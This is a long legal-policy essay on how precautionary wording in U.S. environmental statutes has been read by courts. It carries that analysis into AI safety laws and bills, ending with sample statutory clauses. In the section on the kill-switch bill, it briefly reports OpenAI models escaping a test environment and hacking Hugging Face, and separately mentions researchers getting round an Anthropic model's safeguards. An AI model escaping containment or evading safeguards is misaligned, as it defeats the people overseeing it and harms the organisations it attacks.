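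In the Ninth Circuit's *League of United Latin American Citizens v. Regan* (2021), two of three judges held that EPA had "abdicated" its duty. They reasoned that because the agency had repeatedly concluded that it could not find the limits safe, it had no power to keep them while it did more research. The court gave EPA sixty days to revoke the limits or change them to levels it could find safe.

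Judge Bybee dissented, arguing that the law requires EPA to revoke a limit that is "not safe" and that the majority was wrong to make EPA prove safety. According to the Ninth Circuit staff's summary, he also thought that the majority had overruled EPA's technical judgment and that the short deadline would probably determine the outcome.

The disagreement matters when the evidence establishes neither that a limit is safe nor that it is unsafe. Suppose EPA thinks there is a 70% chance that a residue is harmless. Under the majority's reading, EPA must revoke or tighten the limit because 70% falls short of reasonable certainty. Under Bybee's, EPA can keep the limit because it has not found it unsafe. The text favours the majority. Although it orders EPA to revoke a limit it finds unsafe, it separately bars EPA from leaving a limit in effect without finding it safe.

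EPA revoked all the food limits for chlorpyrifos in August 2021. Sugar beet growers and others sued in the Eighth Circuit. Judge Stras (2023), writing for the court, noted the "tight deadline" from the Ninth Circuit and held that the total ban was arbitrary and capricious. In 2020 EPA had identified eleven crops on which farmers might be able to keep using chlorpyrifos safely if other uses ended, but in 2021 it did not properly consider that option. The Ninth Circuit had expressly allowed EPA to change the limits instead of revoking them. The Eighth Circuit's decision restored the old limits but did not establish that they were safe. In December 2024 EPA proposed to keep limits for the eleven crops and revoke the rest.

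### "Shall", "may" and "from time to time"

These cases depended heavily on small differences in wording.

| Wording | Subject | What EPA must do when it is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| "Shall" set standards for emissions that "in his judgment" contribute to a danger | New vehicles | After a petition, decide whether there is a danger, unless it can reasonably explain why it cannot |
| "Shall from time to time" revise a list | Common air pollutants | List a pollutant once it has judged that the conditions are met, though the Act sets no date for later additions |
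| "Shall" review every five years and revise "as may be appropriate" | Air quality standards | Finish the review and explain any decision to leave a standard unchanged |
| "May" regulate | Fuels | Nothing, though it is free to act |
| "May" leave a limit in effect "only if" it is safe | Pesticide residues | Revoke or change the limit, on the Ninth Circuit's reading |

The last example shows that "may" does not always give an agency a choice, since "may" followed by "only if" forbids action unless a condition is met. "Shall" also imposes a weaker duty if that duty begins only once an official has made a finding. Before 2007, EPA could hope to avoid regulating greenhouse gases from vehicles by never deciding whether the gases were dangerous.

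"From time to time" leaves the timing largely to the agency, but even a fixed date may not produce a prompt decision. Congress told EPA to review its air quality standards by 1980 and every five years thereafter, yet the agency did not decide about sulphur dioxide bursts until 1996. The date did, however, create a duty that the health groups could enforce in court. In the case about lead, Smith took the lack of a timetable in the fuels section as a sign that Congress had not meant fuel controls to replace air quality standards. Very short deadlines carry a different risk. EPA had fourteen years to answer the chlorpyrifos petition, then wrote the ban under an order that gave it sixty days, and a court struck the ban down.

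## 2022 to 2026: precaution mandates after courts stopped deferring on statutory meaning

Judges no longer accept an agency's reading of an unclear statutory phrase merely because it is reasonable, so the wording of a statute matters more than it used to. Between 2022 and 2025 the Supreme Court decided four cases that changed how courts review agencies. All four affect how agencies can use margin-of-safety and endangerment wording, though none was about that wording.

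### What the Supreme Court changed

West Virginia v. EPA (2022) concerned carbon dioxide limits that EPA had set for power stations in 2015, on the assumption that the industry would shift from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Clean Air Act required EPA to base such limits on the "best system of emission reduction". Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, held that this phrase did not authorise EPA to reorganise the country's electricity supply, because under the major questions doctrine an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for a power of that size. The Court did not question EPA's finding that greenhouse gases are dangerous. A precaution mandate can therefore establish how much proof an agency needs before it acts but leave open which measures it may take.

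Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024) had the widest effect. Herring fishing companies objected to paying for federal observers on their boats, and the Court used their case to overrule Chevron, the 1984 precedent that required courts to defer to reasonable agency readings of statutes. Judges must now use "independent judgment" about what a statute means. But Roberts recognised that Congress sometimes leaves a decision to an agency, expressly or through flexible words such as "appropriate". A court must then respect the delegation, decide where it ends and check the agency's reasoning. The phrase "in the judgment of the Administrator" is an express delegation, so judges decide whether EPA may consider cost when it sets an air quality standard, while EPA chooses the level, for example 9 or 10 micrograms per cubic metre.

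A day earlier, in Ohio v. EPA, five justices had temporarily blocked a plan to reduce ozone pollution that drifts across state lines. EPA had designed the plan for 23 states, but court orders in other cases kept it from applying in about half of them. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that EPA had probably failed to explain why the same limits still made sense for the remaining states. Justice Barrett, dissenting for four, thought EPA's method did not depend on the number of states. An agency can thus lose for failing to answer one objection, even when it acts within its powers.

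In FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025), the Court declined to tighten the nondelegation doctrine. The challengers argued that Congress had given the Federal Communications Commission too much power to decide what telephone companies pay into a fund for phone and internet services. The Court upheld the law 6–3. Congress had told the Commission to raise what was "sufficient", and Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, read that word as setting both a minimum and a maximum, much as Justice Scalia had read "requisite" in Whitman.

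### A committee report and the right whale

In Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service (2023), the D.C. Circuit had already limited how far an agency can rely on precaution that Congress did not write into the statute. The case concerned the North Atlantic right whale, of which fewer than 400 remained. Whales die after becoming tangled in fishing rope, but most of these deaths go unseen, and investigators often cannot tell where a rope came from. The Service had to estimate how many whales the American lobster fishery was killing. Where the data left room for different assumptions, it chose pessimistic ones, and its projection far exceeded the number of documented deaths.

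The Service thought the Endangered Species Act required this approach. Congress changed section 7 in 1979 to forbid actions "likely to jeopardize" a species, and a committee report said the new wording still gave the species "the benefit of the doubt". Judge Douglas Ginsburg, writing for the court, held that the report could not add a presumption missing from the statute. The Act required the Service to use the best available data to decide what was likely, not to assume the worst.

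The word "insure" in Section 7 helps the whales. Agencies must "insure" that jeopardy is not likely, and an agency that cannot tell whether it is likely has hardly insured against it. But the word doesn't specify which assumptions scientists should put in a model. Congress could have specified this, as it did when it required an extra tenfold safety margin for children exposed to pesticides.

### From 12 to 9

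Three years later, Ginsburg wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (26 June 2026), which concerned the annual limit on fine particles in the air. In this case, Congress had written the precaution into the statute.

In December 2020, at the end of Trump's first term, EPA had kept the limit on fine particles at 12 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³). Its scientific advisory committee was divided. Some members thought the link between fine particles and death or serious illness was still too uncertain to justify a change. Others pointed to studies that found harm in places with average pollution below 12, and to studies that still found harm after excluding exposures above 12. EPA sided with the first group. It averaged the mean pollution levels from the main studies and got 13.5, which was above the limit.

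Under President Biden, EPA announced in June 2021 that it would reconsider. It supplemented its 2019 scientific assessment with newer studies it thought likely to matter. This time the committee agreed unanimously that 12 was too high. A majority recommended 8 to 10 and the others 10 to 11. In March 2024 EPA chose 9, just below 9.3, the lowest long-term mean in the key American studies.

The choice between the average study and the lowest one made a large difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that three studies find harm in places where pollution averages 9, 13 and 18. The average of the three is 13.3, so a limit of 12 looks protective, even though the people in the first study were breathing air that already met it. But a study's mean is not the level at which harm begins, because some people in the first study breathed dirtier air than others and may account for most of the effect.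 In 2020 the EPA had given this kind of reason for being cautious about comparing study means with the limit. Studies that exclude the higher exposures partly address this concern.

### EPA turns against its own rule

Industry groups and 25 states challenged the new limit. EPA defended it when the court heard the case in December 2024. After President Trump returned to office the next month, EPA asked for delays and said it planned to write a replacement rule. In November 2025 it instead asked the court to strike down the 2024 rule, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Respondents’ Motion for Vacatur*. EPA now agreed with the challengers that it had lacked authority to make the rule and should have considered cost. Other states and health groups that had joined the case to support the rule kept defending it.

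EPA based its argument about authority on two provisions. The 1970 Act provides that a standard "may be revised in the same manner as promulgated". In 1977 Congress required EPA to complete a "thorough review" of the science and the standards every five years and make appropriate revisions. The next sentence of the statute allows EPA to act "earlier or more frequently". EPA and the challengers argued that any revision, early or not, required a thorough review first, and everyone agreed that EPA had not done one.

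Ginsburg read the statute independently, as Loper Bright requires. He held that the 1970 provision already let EPA revise a standard, and that Congress did not remove that power when it added a regular deadline in 1977. The sentence about early action mentions review but omits the word "thorough". Requiring EPA to reassess the whole field before responding to a few important studies would also defeat the purpose of letting it act early. EPA must still complete its full review every five years.

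If the court had accepted EPA's new legal position, the agency could have removed the limit without proposing a replacement or answering public comments. Even before 2024, courts seldom deferred to a reading that an agency first adopted during a lawsuit, so Loper Bright may not have changed the result. It did simplify the court's task, because the court could treat EPA's new position as just another argument about the text.

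EPA can still change the limit of 9 after the ruling. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *PM2.5 NAAQS Quick Take* (2026) explains that the ruling confirms EPA's power to revise standards more quickly when new science emerges. EPA could also use that power to propose a looser limit early, if it can show that the new limit protects health with an adequate margin of safety.

### Cost and attainability

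Whitman bars EPA from considering cost when it sets a standard. The challengers argued that this bar applies only to choosing the new number, and that EPA must consider cost when it decides whether to revise a standard. The Act calls for revisions "as may be appropriate", and the Supreme Court had held in Michigan v. EPA (2015), a case about toxic pollution from power stations, that "appropriate and necessary" requires some attention to cost.

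The D.C. Circuit rejected the distinction because considering cost at either stage would have the same effect on the standard. If EPA kept a weak limit because a stricter one would be expensive, cost would determine the level of protection. The statute also requires revisions that are appropriate "in accordance with" its provision on protecting public health. Scalia wrote the Supreme Court's opinions in both Whitman and Michigan, and in Michigan he distinguished Whitman because air quality standards rest expressly on health.

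The challengers also wanted EPA to consider whether the limit was attainable. This was a serious practical concern, since EPA estimated in 2022 that wildland fires produce 44% of fine particles. Ginsburg followed Murray Energy in leaving such problems to the enforcement stage. Industry had also accused EPA of exaggerating the new limit's benefits, since most places already had much cleaner air than the old limit required. He replied that EPA could measure the benefits partly by assuming that pollution would rise to the old limit without a new one.

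### Why the evidence was enough

EPA had to explain why it had moved from 12 to 9 in just over three years. In court, it cited new studies, the committee's unanimous advice and a different view of the older evidence. Some of the new studies controlled better for confounding factors, and one supplied the figure of 9.3. Most of the committee's members had changed since 2020. Of the two who served both times, one had supported 12 before and now thought it inadequate.

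The states suspected that the real reason was politics. They pointed to President Biden's order on climate change and environmental justice, which had prompted the review. The court found nothing in the record to show that EPA had based the new limit on either concern.

Industry's most specific objection was that EPA's evidence supported a limit of 10. EPA's analysis indicated that a limit 15% to 18% above a study's mean would generally keep people's exposure below that mean. This is because a limit applies at the most polluted monitor in an area, where the air is dirtier than what most residents breathe. For a mean of 9.3, that gives a limit of 10.7 to 11.0. EPA replied that it also wanted to protect people who live near those monitors, which required a limit below 9.3. The court accepted this as a permissible choice.

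Ginsburg gave EPA "an extreme degree of deference" on technical evidence and accepted that the Act leaves the limit to the Administrator's judgment. He did not hold that 9 was the only lawful limit. EPA admitted that the studies still had uncertainties, and every member of the committee had recommended a limit between 8 and 11. Health groups and some states had challenged the 2020 decision to keep the limit at 12, but that case had been on hold for more than five years, so no court has decided whether EPA gave too much weight to uncertainty in 2020.

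### The petitions to the Supreme Court

On 28 August 2026 the states and the industry groups separately asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, filed for 25 states and a Texas environmental agency, raises two questions. The first is whether EPA may skip a thorough review when it revises a standard before the five years are up. The second is whether the Act bars EPA from considering cost and feasibility when it decides whether to revise a standard early.

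The states argued that little in the science had changed. By their count, EPA relied on only two new studies that used readings from ground monitors alone, and only one of those had a mean below 12. EPA acknowledged many of the same uncertainties as in 2020 but decided "to place less weight" on them. The states' account is fair but partial, since it leaves out the improved methods in other studies and the committee's unanimous view. The words "in the judgment of the Administrator" also give EPA this kind of decision. The states object that an Administrator can make it so soon after a predecessor decided the other way.

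They also pointed out that the D.C. Circuit has never struck down a tightened health standard because the evidence was too weak, and used this to show that ordinary judicial review is a poor substitute for a thorough review.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the industry groups also made the procedural argument that the D.C. Circuit had relied on the 1970 provision although EPA had never invoked it. Courts generally uphold an agency's action only on grounds that the agency itself gave. Ginsburg had answered that this rule does not apply to the meaning of statutes, and that EPA had in any case cited the provision in its replies to public comments.

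Four justices must vote to take a case, Chemnick (2026) noted in *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*. In late November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the industry case as pending and listed a federal brief supporting the challengers. The limit of 9 micrograms per cubic meter remains in force. According to the Kentucky Attorney General, it already applies to new permits, and a trial court in California has ordered EPA to decide by 6 February 2027 which areas fail to meet it.

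### What a grant could put at risk

A ruling for the challengers on the first question alone would do limited damage to the margin of safety. The annual limit would presumably return to 12 until EPA completed a thorough review, and EPA could then lower it again on uncertain evidence and without considering cost. The challengers' reading is also plausible, because Congress may have meant the sentence about acting "earlier or more frequently" to change only the timing of a review. If the justices thought the D.C. Circuit had relied on the wrong provision, they could send the case back without interpreting the review requirement.

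The second question, whether cost should count when EPA acts early, is more dangerous. The states say it should, and that Whitman covered only the choice of a standard in a regular review. But they rely on the word "appropriate", which appears in the sentence about regular reviews and not in the one about early revisions. If that word allows EPA to consider cost at all, it is hard to see why it would do so only for early revisions. EPA could then refuse to update any outdated limit because the change would be expensive. Whitman would still prevent EPA from considering cost when it chose a new number, but EPA might never reach that stage.

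The states also raised a constitutional argument, mainly to support their reading of the Act. They said that if EPA may ignore cost, it could set a limit for fine particles that allowed no risk at all. They cited West Virginia for the idea that Congress would want to make such basic trade-offs itself, and Consumers' Research for the point that powers over the whole economy need more guidance.

Part of the challengers' argument works against them, because letting EPA balance health against cost would give it another factor to weigh and so more discretion. Yet Judge Williams's 1999 objection still has some force, since considering cost would at least give EPA a reason to stop tightening the limit on a pollutant with no safe level. The Supreme Court rejected that objection in Whitman, but the challengers can still ask it to reconsider. If it did, other statutes that protect health without mentioning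 cost could face the same attack. Such a broad ruling is unlikely for now, because six justices applied the existing test in 2025.

### Lead Industries without deference

A court today could not defer to EPA's reading of the Clean Air Act as Judge Wright did in 1980, but most of his decision does not depend on that deference.

| Holding in 1980 | Main support | Position after Loper Bright |
|---|---|---|
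| EPA may not consider cost | Text and structure of the Act | Secure, since the Supreme Court reached the same reading in Whitman |
| EPA may act on effects whose medical importance is disputed | The margin-of-safety wording, with deference as a second ground | A court would read the words itself, probably with the same result |
| EPA may choose how to build in the margin | No method in the Act, and a policy judgment | Within the express delegation to the Administrator |
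| 30 µg/dl was a reasonable maximum for a child's blood lead | The scientific record and deference to EPA's judgment | Still EPA's choice, but it would need a fuller explanation |

The holding on disputed effects relied most on deference. A judge today would have to decide independently whether the Act limits EPA to effects that are clearly harmful. If the Act does not, EPA would still decide whether a particular change in a child's blood is worth preventing, because that is a judgment about health.

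Wright also relied on the Senate committee's 1970 report. After Maine Lobstermen, an agency would be unwise to depend on a report like that, but this one only helps to explain words that Congress put in the Act, "an adequate margin of safety." The Service in Maine Lobstermen had a report but no matching words in the statute. In the D.C. Circuit's 2026 opinion, Ginsburg quoted Lead Industries for the rule that an agency told to consider only certain factors may not add others, which a court can apply without deference.

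*Ethyl* relied on deference to EPA's reading of "will endanger", and it would have been more open to challenge if Congress had not replaced those words in 1977.

The lead standard would be most vulnerable today because EPA did not fully explain why it chose a maximum blood lead level of 30 over 35. In Ohio, five justices blocked a major rule over a similar gap in the agency's explanation. In 2024 EPA explained why it had chosen 9 over 10, and Ginsburg could cite that explanation.

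## 2024 to 2026: the wording of AI safety laws and bills

State laws on catastrophic AI risk mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Several bills in Congress would let a federal official stop a company from using or releasing a model. Only those bills fully raise the question courts faced over lead and benzene, which is whether an agency may restrict something before anyone has proved it harmful. Nearly all of these laws and bills cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which legislators usually identify by the amount of computing used to train them.

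### State laws

California's SB 1047 came closest in wording to the old chemical statutes. It would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model would "cause or materially enable a critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The phrase "an unreasonable risk" also appears in the Toxic Substances Control Act, under which a court once demanded detailed comparisons of cost. But under SB 1047, the developer would have judged the risk of its own model instead of a state agency, and the state's attorney general could have sued if the judgment looked wrong. A court would then have had to decide what was unreasonable without any agency reasoning to review.

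Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a law review note on the bill, describes a weakness in its coverage, which was limited to models that both used more than 10²⁶ operations in training and cost more than $100 million. Analysts expected the price of that much computing to fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029, so powerful models would have fallen outside the law as they became cheaper to train. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold but not the dollar one. An early version also covered any model likely to perform as well as those above the threshold, but legislators removed that clause under political pressure. The 1970 Clean Air Act had a similar gap, since its margin of safety did not apply to pollutants that EPA had not listed.

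California enacted a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing such risks, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. The law neither requires officials to find that a model is dangerous nor lets them block one. If the attorney general sues, the court must decide whether the company published and followed its plan, and it can do so without deciding how dangerous the model is.

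New York's RAISE Act changed in the same direction. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's law, and the amendments removed the prohibition. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

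Hawaii's SB 2572, a 2024 bill, went furthest towards precaution. It endorsed the precautionary principle by name and would have kept AI products off the market until their developers gave a new state office proof of safety. This resembles the federal rule for colour additives, under which missing data count against the manufacturer. The legislature did not pass the bill.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses the broader term "systemic risk". It covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and significantly affect the EU market, either because the models are widely used or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths. It presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual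 American figure. Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission can demand further measures if its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", and it can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act describes the harm less precisely than the American definitions do, but it sets a fairly clear standard of evidence, while they are vague about how likely the harm has to be.

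### The Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of a federal AI law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. It would also block state laws on AI development for three years. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* called the draft a "visibility" bill rather than a "control" bill.

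The phrase most open to dispute is "foreseeable and material risk", which the draft shares with SB 53. "Foreseeable" resembles the Clean Air Act's "may reasonably be anticipated", and a developer could argue that "material" means much the same as "significant" in the Benzene decision. In a disclosure law, however, the dispute would only be about what a company has to write about.

Unlike the state laws, the draft did not require the harm to come from a single incident, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. If a model helped criminals carry out ten cyberattacks, each causing $200 million in damage, the $2 billion total would exceed the draft's threshold, but no single attack would meet California's. The draft's approach resembles EPA's practice of adding up lead from several sources, which the D.C. Circuit accepted in *Ethyl*.

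The draft's effect on state law drew the strongest objections. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought blocking so many state laws made it "net-negative as written". The sponsors never introduced the whole draft. In July they turned its main provisions on frontier models into a separate bill and added a power to stop a model.

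### What "imminent" means in the FRONTIER Act

Under section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act*, a 2026 U.S. House bill, the Secretary of Commerce "may" suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that the model presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill takes most of its definition of catastrophic risk from SB 53, including the requirement that the harm come from a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

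"Imminent" is the word in the bill most likely to be disputed in court. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which doesn't make clear whether the risk or the disaster has to be close. Suppose a model could help a terrorist group make a biological weapon, but no known group is trying. The Secretary could argue that the risk is already present. The developer could reply that every existing risk is present in that sense, so "imminent" would add nothing. The definition's wording supports the Secretary, but courts are reluctant to read a word as having no effect.

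The closest older phrase is "imminent hazard to the public safety" in federal drug law. The Supreme Court's approval of that wording in *Whitman* helps the FRONTIER Act survive a nondelegation challenge but does not settle how soon the harm must be expected. In *Reserve Mining*, the court ordered gradual changes to address a danger that was not imminent. If a court read the FRONTIER Act to require an imminent disaster, a Secretary with comparable evidence about a model could not issue any order.

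The bill also gives no figure for how likely the harm must be. Suppose the Secretary's experts see a 2% chance that a model will contribute to an attack killing 10,000 people. The expected toll is 200 deaths, and under *Ethyl* the severity of the harm could make up for its low probability. The developer could argue that Congress deliberately left this weighing out of the emergency trigger, because another definition in the bill mentions the "probability and magnitude" of risks and the trigger does not. The Secretary's best answer is that "risk" ordinarily includes both probability and magnitude.

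Section 8 also lacks the phrase "in the judgment of", which Congress added to the Clean Air Act in 1977. The Secretary would still decide what the evidence shows about a model. But under Loper Bright, a judge would decide independently what "imminent" and "material" mean, and little in the bill explicitly leaves those meanings to the Secretary.

### Benefits count in one part of the bill but not the other

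Section 8 does not mention cost, but another part of the bill requires a model's benefits to be weighed against its dangers. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess their safety measures continuously. The duty applies to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The measures are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk".

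Under this test, a more profitable model is allowed to be more dangerous. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $40 billion and a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 2%. If the benefits double, the tolerated chance rises to 4%. Judge Bork's two steps for vinyl chloride prevented this kind of result, but the FRONTIER Act has no separate decision about what is safe and no margin of safety. It resembles the original Toxic Substances Control Act, which also weighed benefits.

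A model could therefore pass its verification and still receive an emergency order. The developer would probably argue that the order was arbitrary because the Secretary had ignored benefits that Congress cared about elsewhere in the same law. *Whitman* and *Lead Industries* suggest instead that Congress mentions such factors where it wants them considered. But those cases concerned a duty to set standards. Section 8 only says that the Secretary "may" act, so it probably allows the Secretary to decline to issue an order that would be very costly.

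### Forty-five days without ordinary court review

The Secretary can start with a provisional order, which needs only a "preliminary determination" of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. Courts may block a provisional order only on a constitutional claim until a final order replaces it. In *Reserve Mining*, by contrast, an appeals court suspended a shutdown within two days. A developer that wanted a quick ruling would have a strong incentive to argue that the procedure denied it due process.

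The order lapses after at most 45 days, so the government must also act quickly. A developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has thirty days to hold it and reach a decision. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order. If the Secretary misses that deadline, he or she can issue another provisional order against the same activity only if the facts are materially different.

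A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis and main reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on current facts. If the Commerce Department has published relevant testing methods, the Secretary must apply them first. This requirement should make findings easier to review, but it gives a cautious Secretary a reason not to publish any methods. At the hearing, the Secretary must support the provisional order with "adequate evidence", a term the bill does not define. A trial court in Washington can review the final order under the arbitrary-and-capricious test, with an appeal to the D.C. Circuit. Companies that disobey an order face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

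The bill does little to make a reluctant Secretary act. A verification organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must report it within 72 hours, but the Secretary only has to consider the report. The bill's main command is that the Secretary "shall" lift an order once the risk is no longer imminent. Unlike the states in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, outsiders would therefore have no duty to regulate that they could enforce.

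### What the FRONTIER Act would close off

The bill would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the government used another route in June 2026, when the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon researchers found a way around one model's safeguards. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. The FRONTIER Act would make such controls unenforceable if they rested "in substantial part" on an imminent catastrophic risk, and courts would have to decide whether they did.

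The Commerce Department could also raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them. SB 1047 had a similar flaw.

States would lose the power to impose new duties on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. In their summary, the sponsors name the California and New York laws and a similar one in Illinois as targets. The bar on state approval requirements would probably cover Hawaii's proof-of-safety rule. A plain ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, like the one in SB 1047, fits less clearly into any of the three areas, so a court might let a state keep one.

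### The "kill switch" bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a narrower bill on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. According to Roll Call, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, including a loss of control, and developers who disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

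"Loss of control" is likely to be the disputed phrase. Whether it has happened is mainly a question of fact, so an agency could often prove it without predicting a catastrophe. The nearest older wording is the "grave danger" that OSHA must find before issuing an emergency standard, but that phrase requires a judgment about severity. The bill leaves the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the same department, to define which companies, models and incidents are covered. Opponents could argue that Congress let the agency define too much of what triggers the law, though the Supreme Court's recent nondelegation rulings make that argument hard to win.

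The table compares the main wordings. The disclosure column covers SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the Great American AI Act draft.

| | SB 1047 | Disclosure laws | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Lieu-Moran bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Releasing or using a model with an "unreasonable risk" | Being a covered developer, or having an incident | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | An emergency such as loss of control |
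| Likelihood | "Unreasonable" | "Foreseeable and material" | "Foreseeable and material", and "present or impending" | Agency rules would define covered incidents |
| Severity | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage, among others | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as the disclosure laws | Agency rules would define covered incidents |
| Who judges | Developer, then a court | Developer, with outside auditors in the federal draft | Secretary of Commerce | Homeland Security |
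| Does cost count? | Probably, through "unreasonable" | Not in the definition of risk | Not mentioned | Not in the reported terms |
| Margin of safety | None | None | None | None reported |
| What the government can do | Sue for an order or penalties | Seek penalties for breaking the disclosure rules | Suspend or restrict a model | Order a shutdown or limits |
| What a court decides | Whether the risk was unreasonable | Whether the developer complied | Whether a final order was arbitrary or unlawful | Not reported |

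### Other proposals, and where the bills stand

Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, have been negotiating a bill that may have better prospects. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that sources considered it the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that it would impose a "duty of care" to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. The senators had published no text by mid-September. If the bill uses the word "unsafe", companies will cite the Benzene decision to argue that safe does not mean free of risk. A duty of care usually requires what a reasonable company would do, so cost would probably be a factor,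 much as it was under the "unreasonable risk" standard before 2016.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a flat and permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, enforced by a new Cabinet department (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill most resembles the Delaney Clauses, so the argument would be about whether a particular system counts as superintelligence rather than about cost or the size of the risk. An earlier bill would ban the release of advanced models unless the developer took part in an Energy Department evaluation programme (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). A court could enforce that ban by checking whether the company had taken part, without deciding whether its model was dangerous.

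Two proposals came late in the year. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their planned SAFE AI Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). An outline has no operative wording for a court to interpret. On 3 December, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service, Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act and described it as oversight of the most advanced and dangerous AI development. In September he had favoured independent monitors inside AI companies who would evaluate and report risks (Schiff, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). If the bill relies on monitors alone, it belongs with the disclosure laws. The older cases on uncertain harm would matter only if an agency could restrict a model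 based on a monitor's report.

None of these federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. After the Hugging Face incident, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted the committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

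## How an AI statute could be worded to survive review

None of the AI laws and bills above includes a margin of safety, and the FRONTIER Act never requires the Secretary of Commerce to decide whether a model is dangerous. The sample clauses below show how Congress could fill those gaps, mostly with wording that courts have already read in an agency's favour. None of the clauses comes from a bill. They assume that the Secretary would run the programme and that the statute defines a "catastrophic harm" as the deaths of more than 50 people in one incident or a connected series of incidents.

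### When the Secretary may act

> *Illustration (trigger):* The Secretary shall require safeguards for a frontier model if, in the Secretary's judgment, the model may reasonably be anticipated to contribute, alone or with other tools, to a catastrophic harm. The Secretary shall weigh the severity of the harm together with its probability, and need not find that the harm is imminent or more likely than not.

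The first sentence follows the wording Congress put into the Clean Air Act in 1977. The phrase "in the judgment of the Secretary" is an express delegation, so under Loper Bright a court would decide what the Secretary has to predict and whether the reasoning was sound, but leave the prediction itself to the Secretary. The words "alone or with other tools" let the Secretary consider the combined danger from several sources, as EPA did with lead. They are included because anyone planning an attack would use more than a chatbot.

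The second sentence puts in the statute a rule that the D.C. Circuit accepted in *Ethyl*, that a severe harm can justify action at a low probability. Without that sentence, the rule would rest on one appeals court's reading of "endanger", which another court might not follow. The sentence also blocks an argument from the Benzene decision, in which three Justices expected OSHA to show that a significant risk was "more likely than not". Drafters should also keep "reasonably necessary" out of the general definitions, since the Supreme Court used that phrase to narrow the OSH Act.

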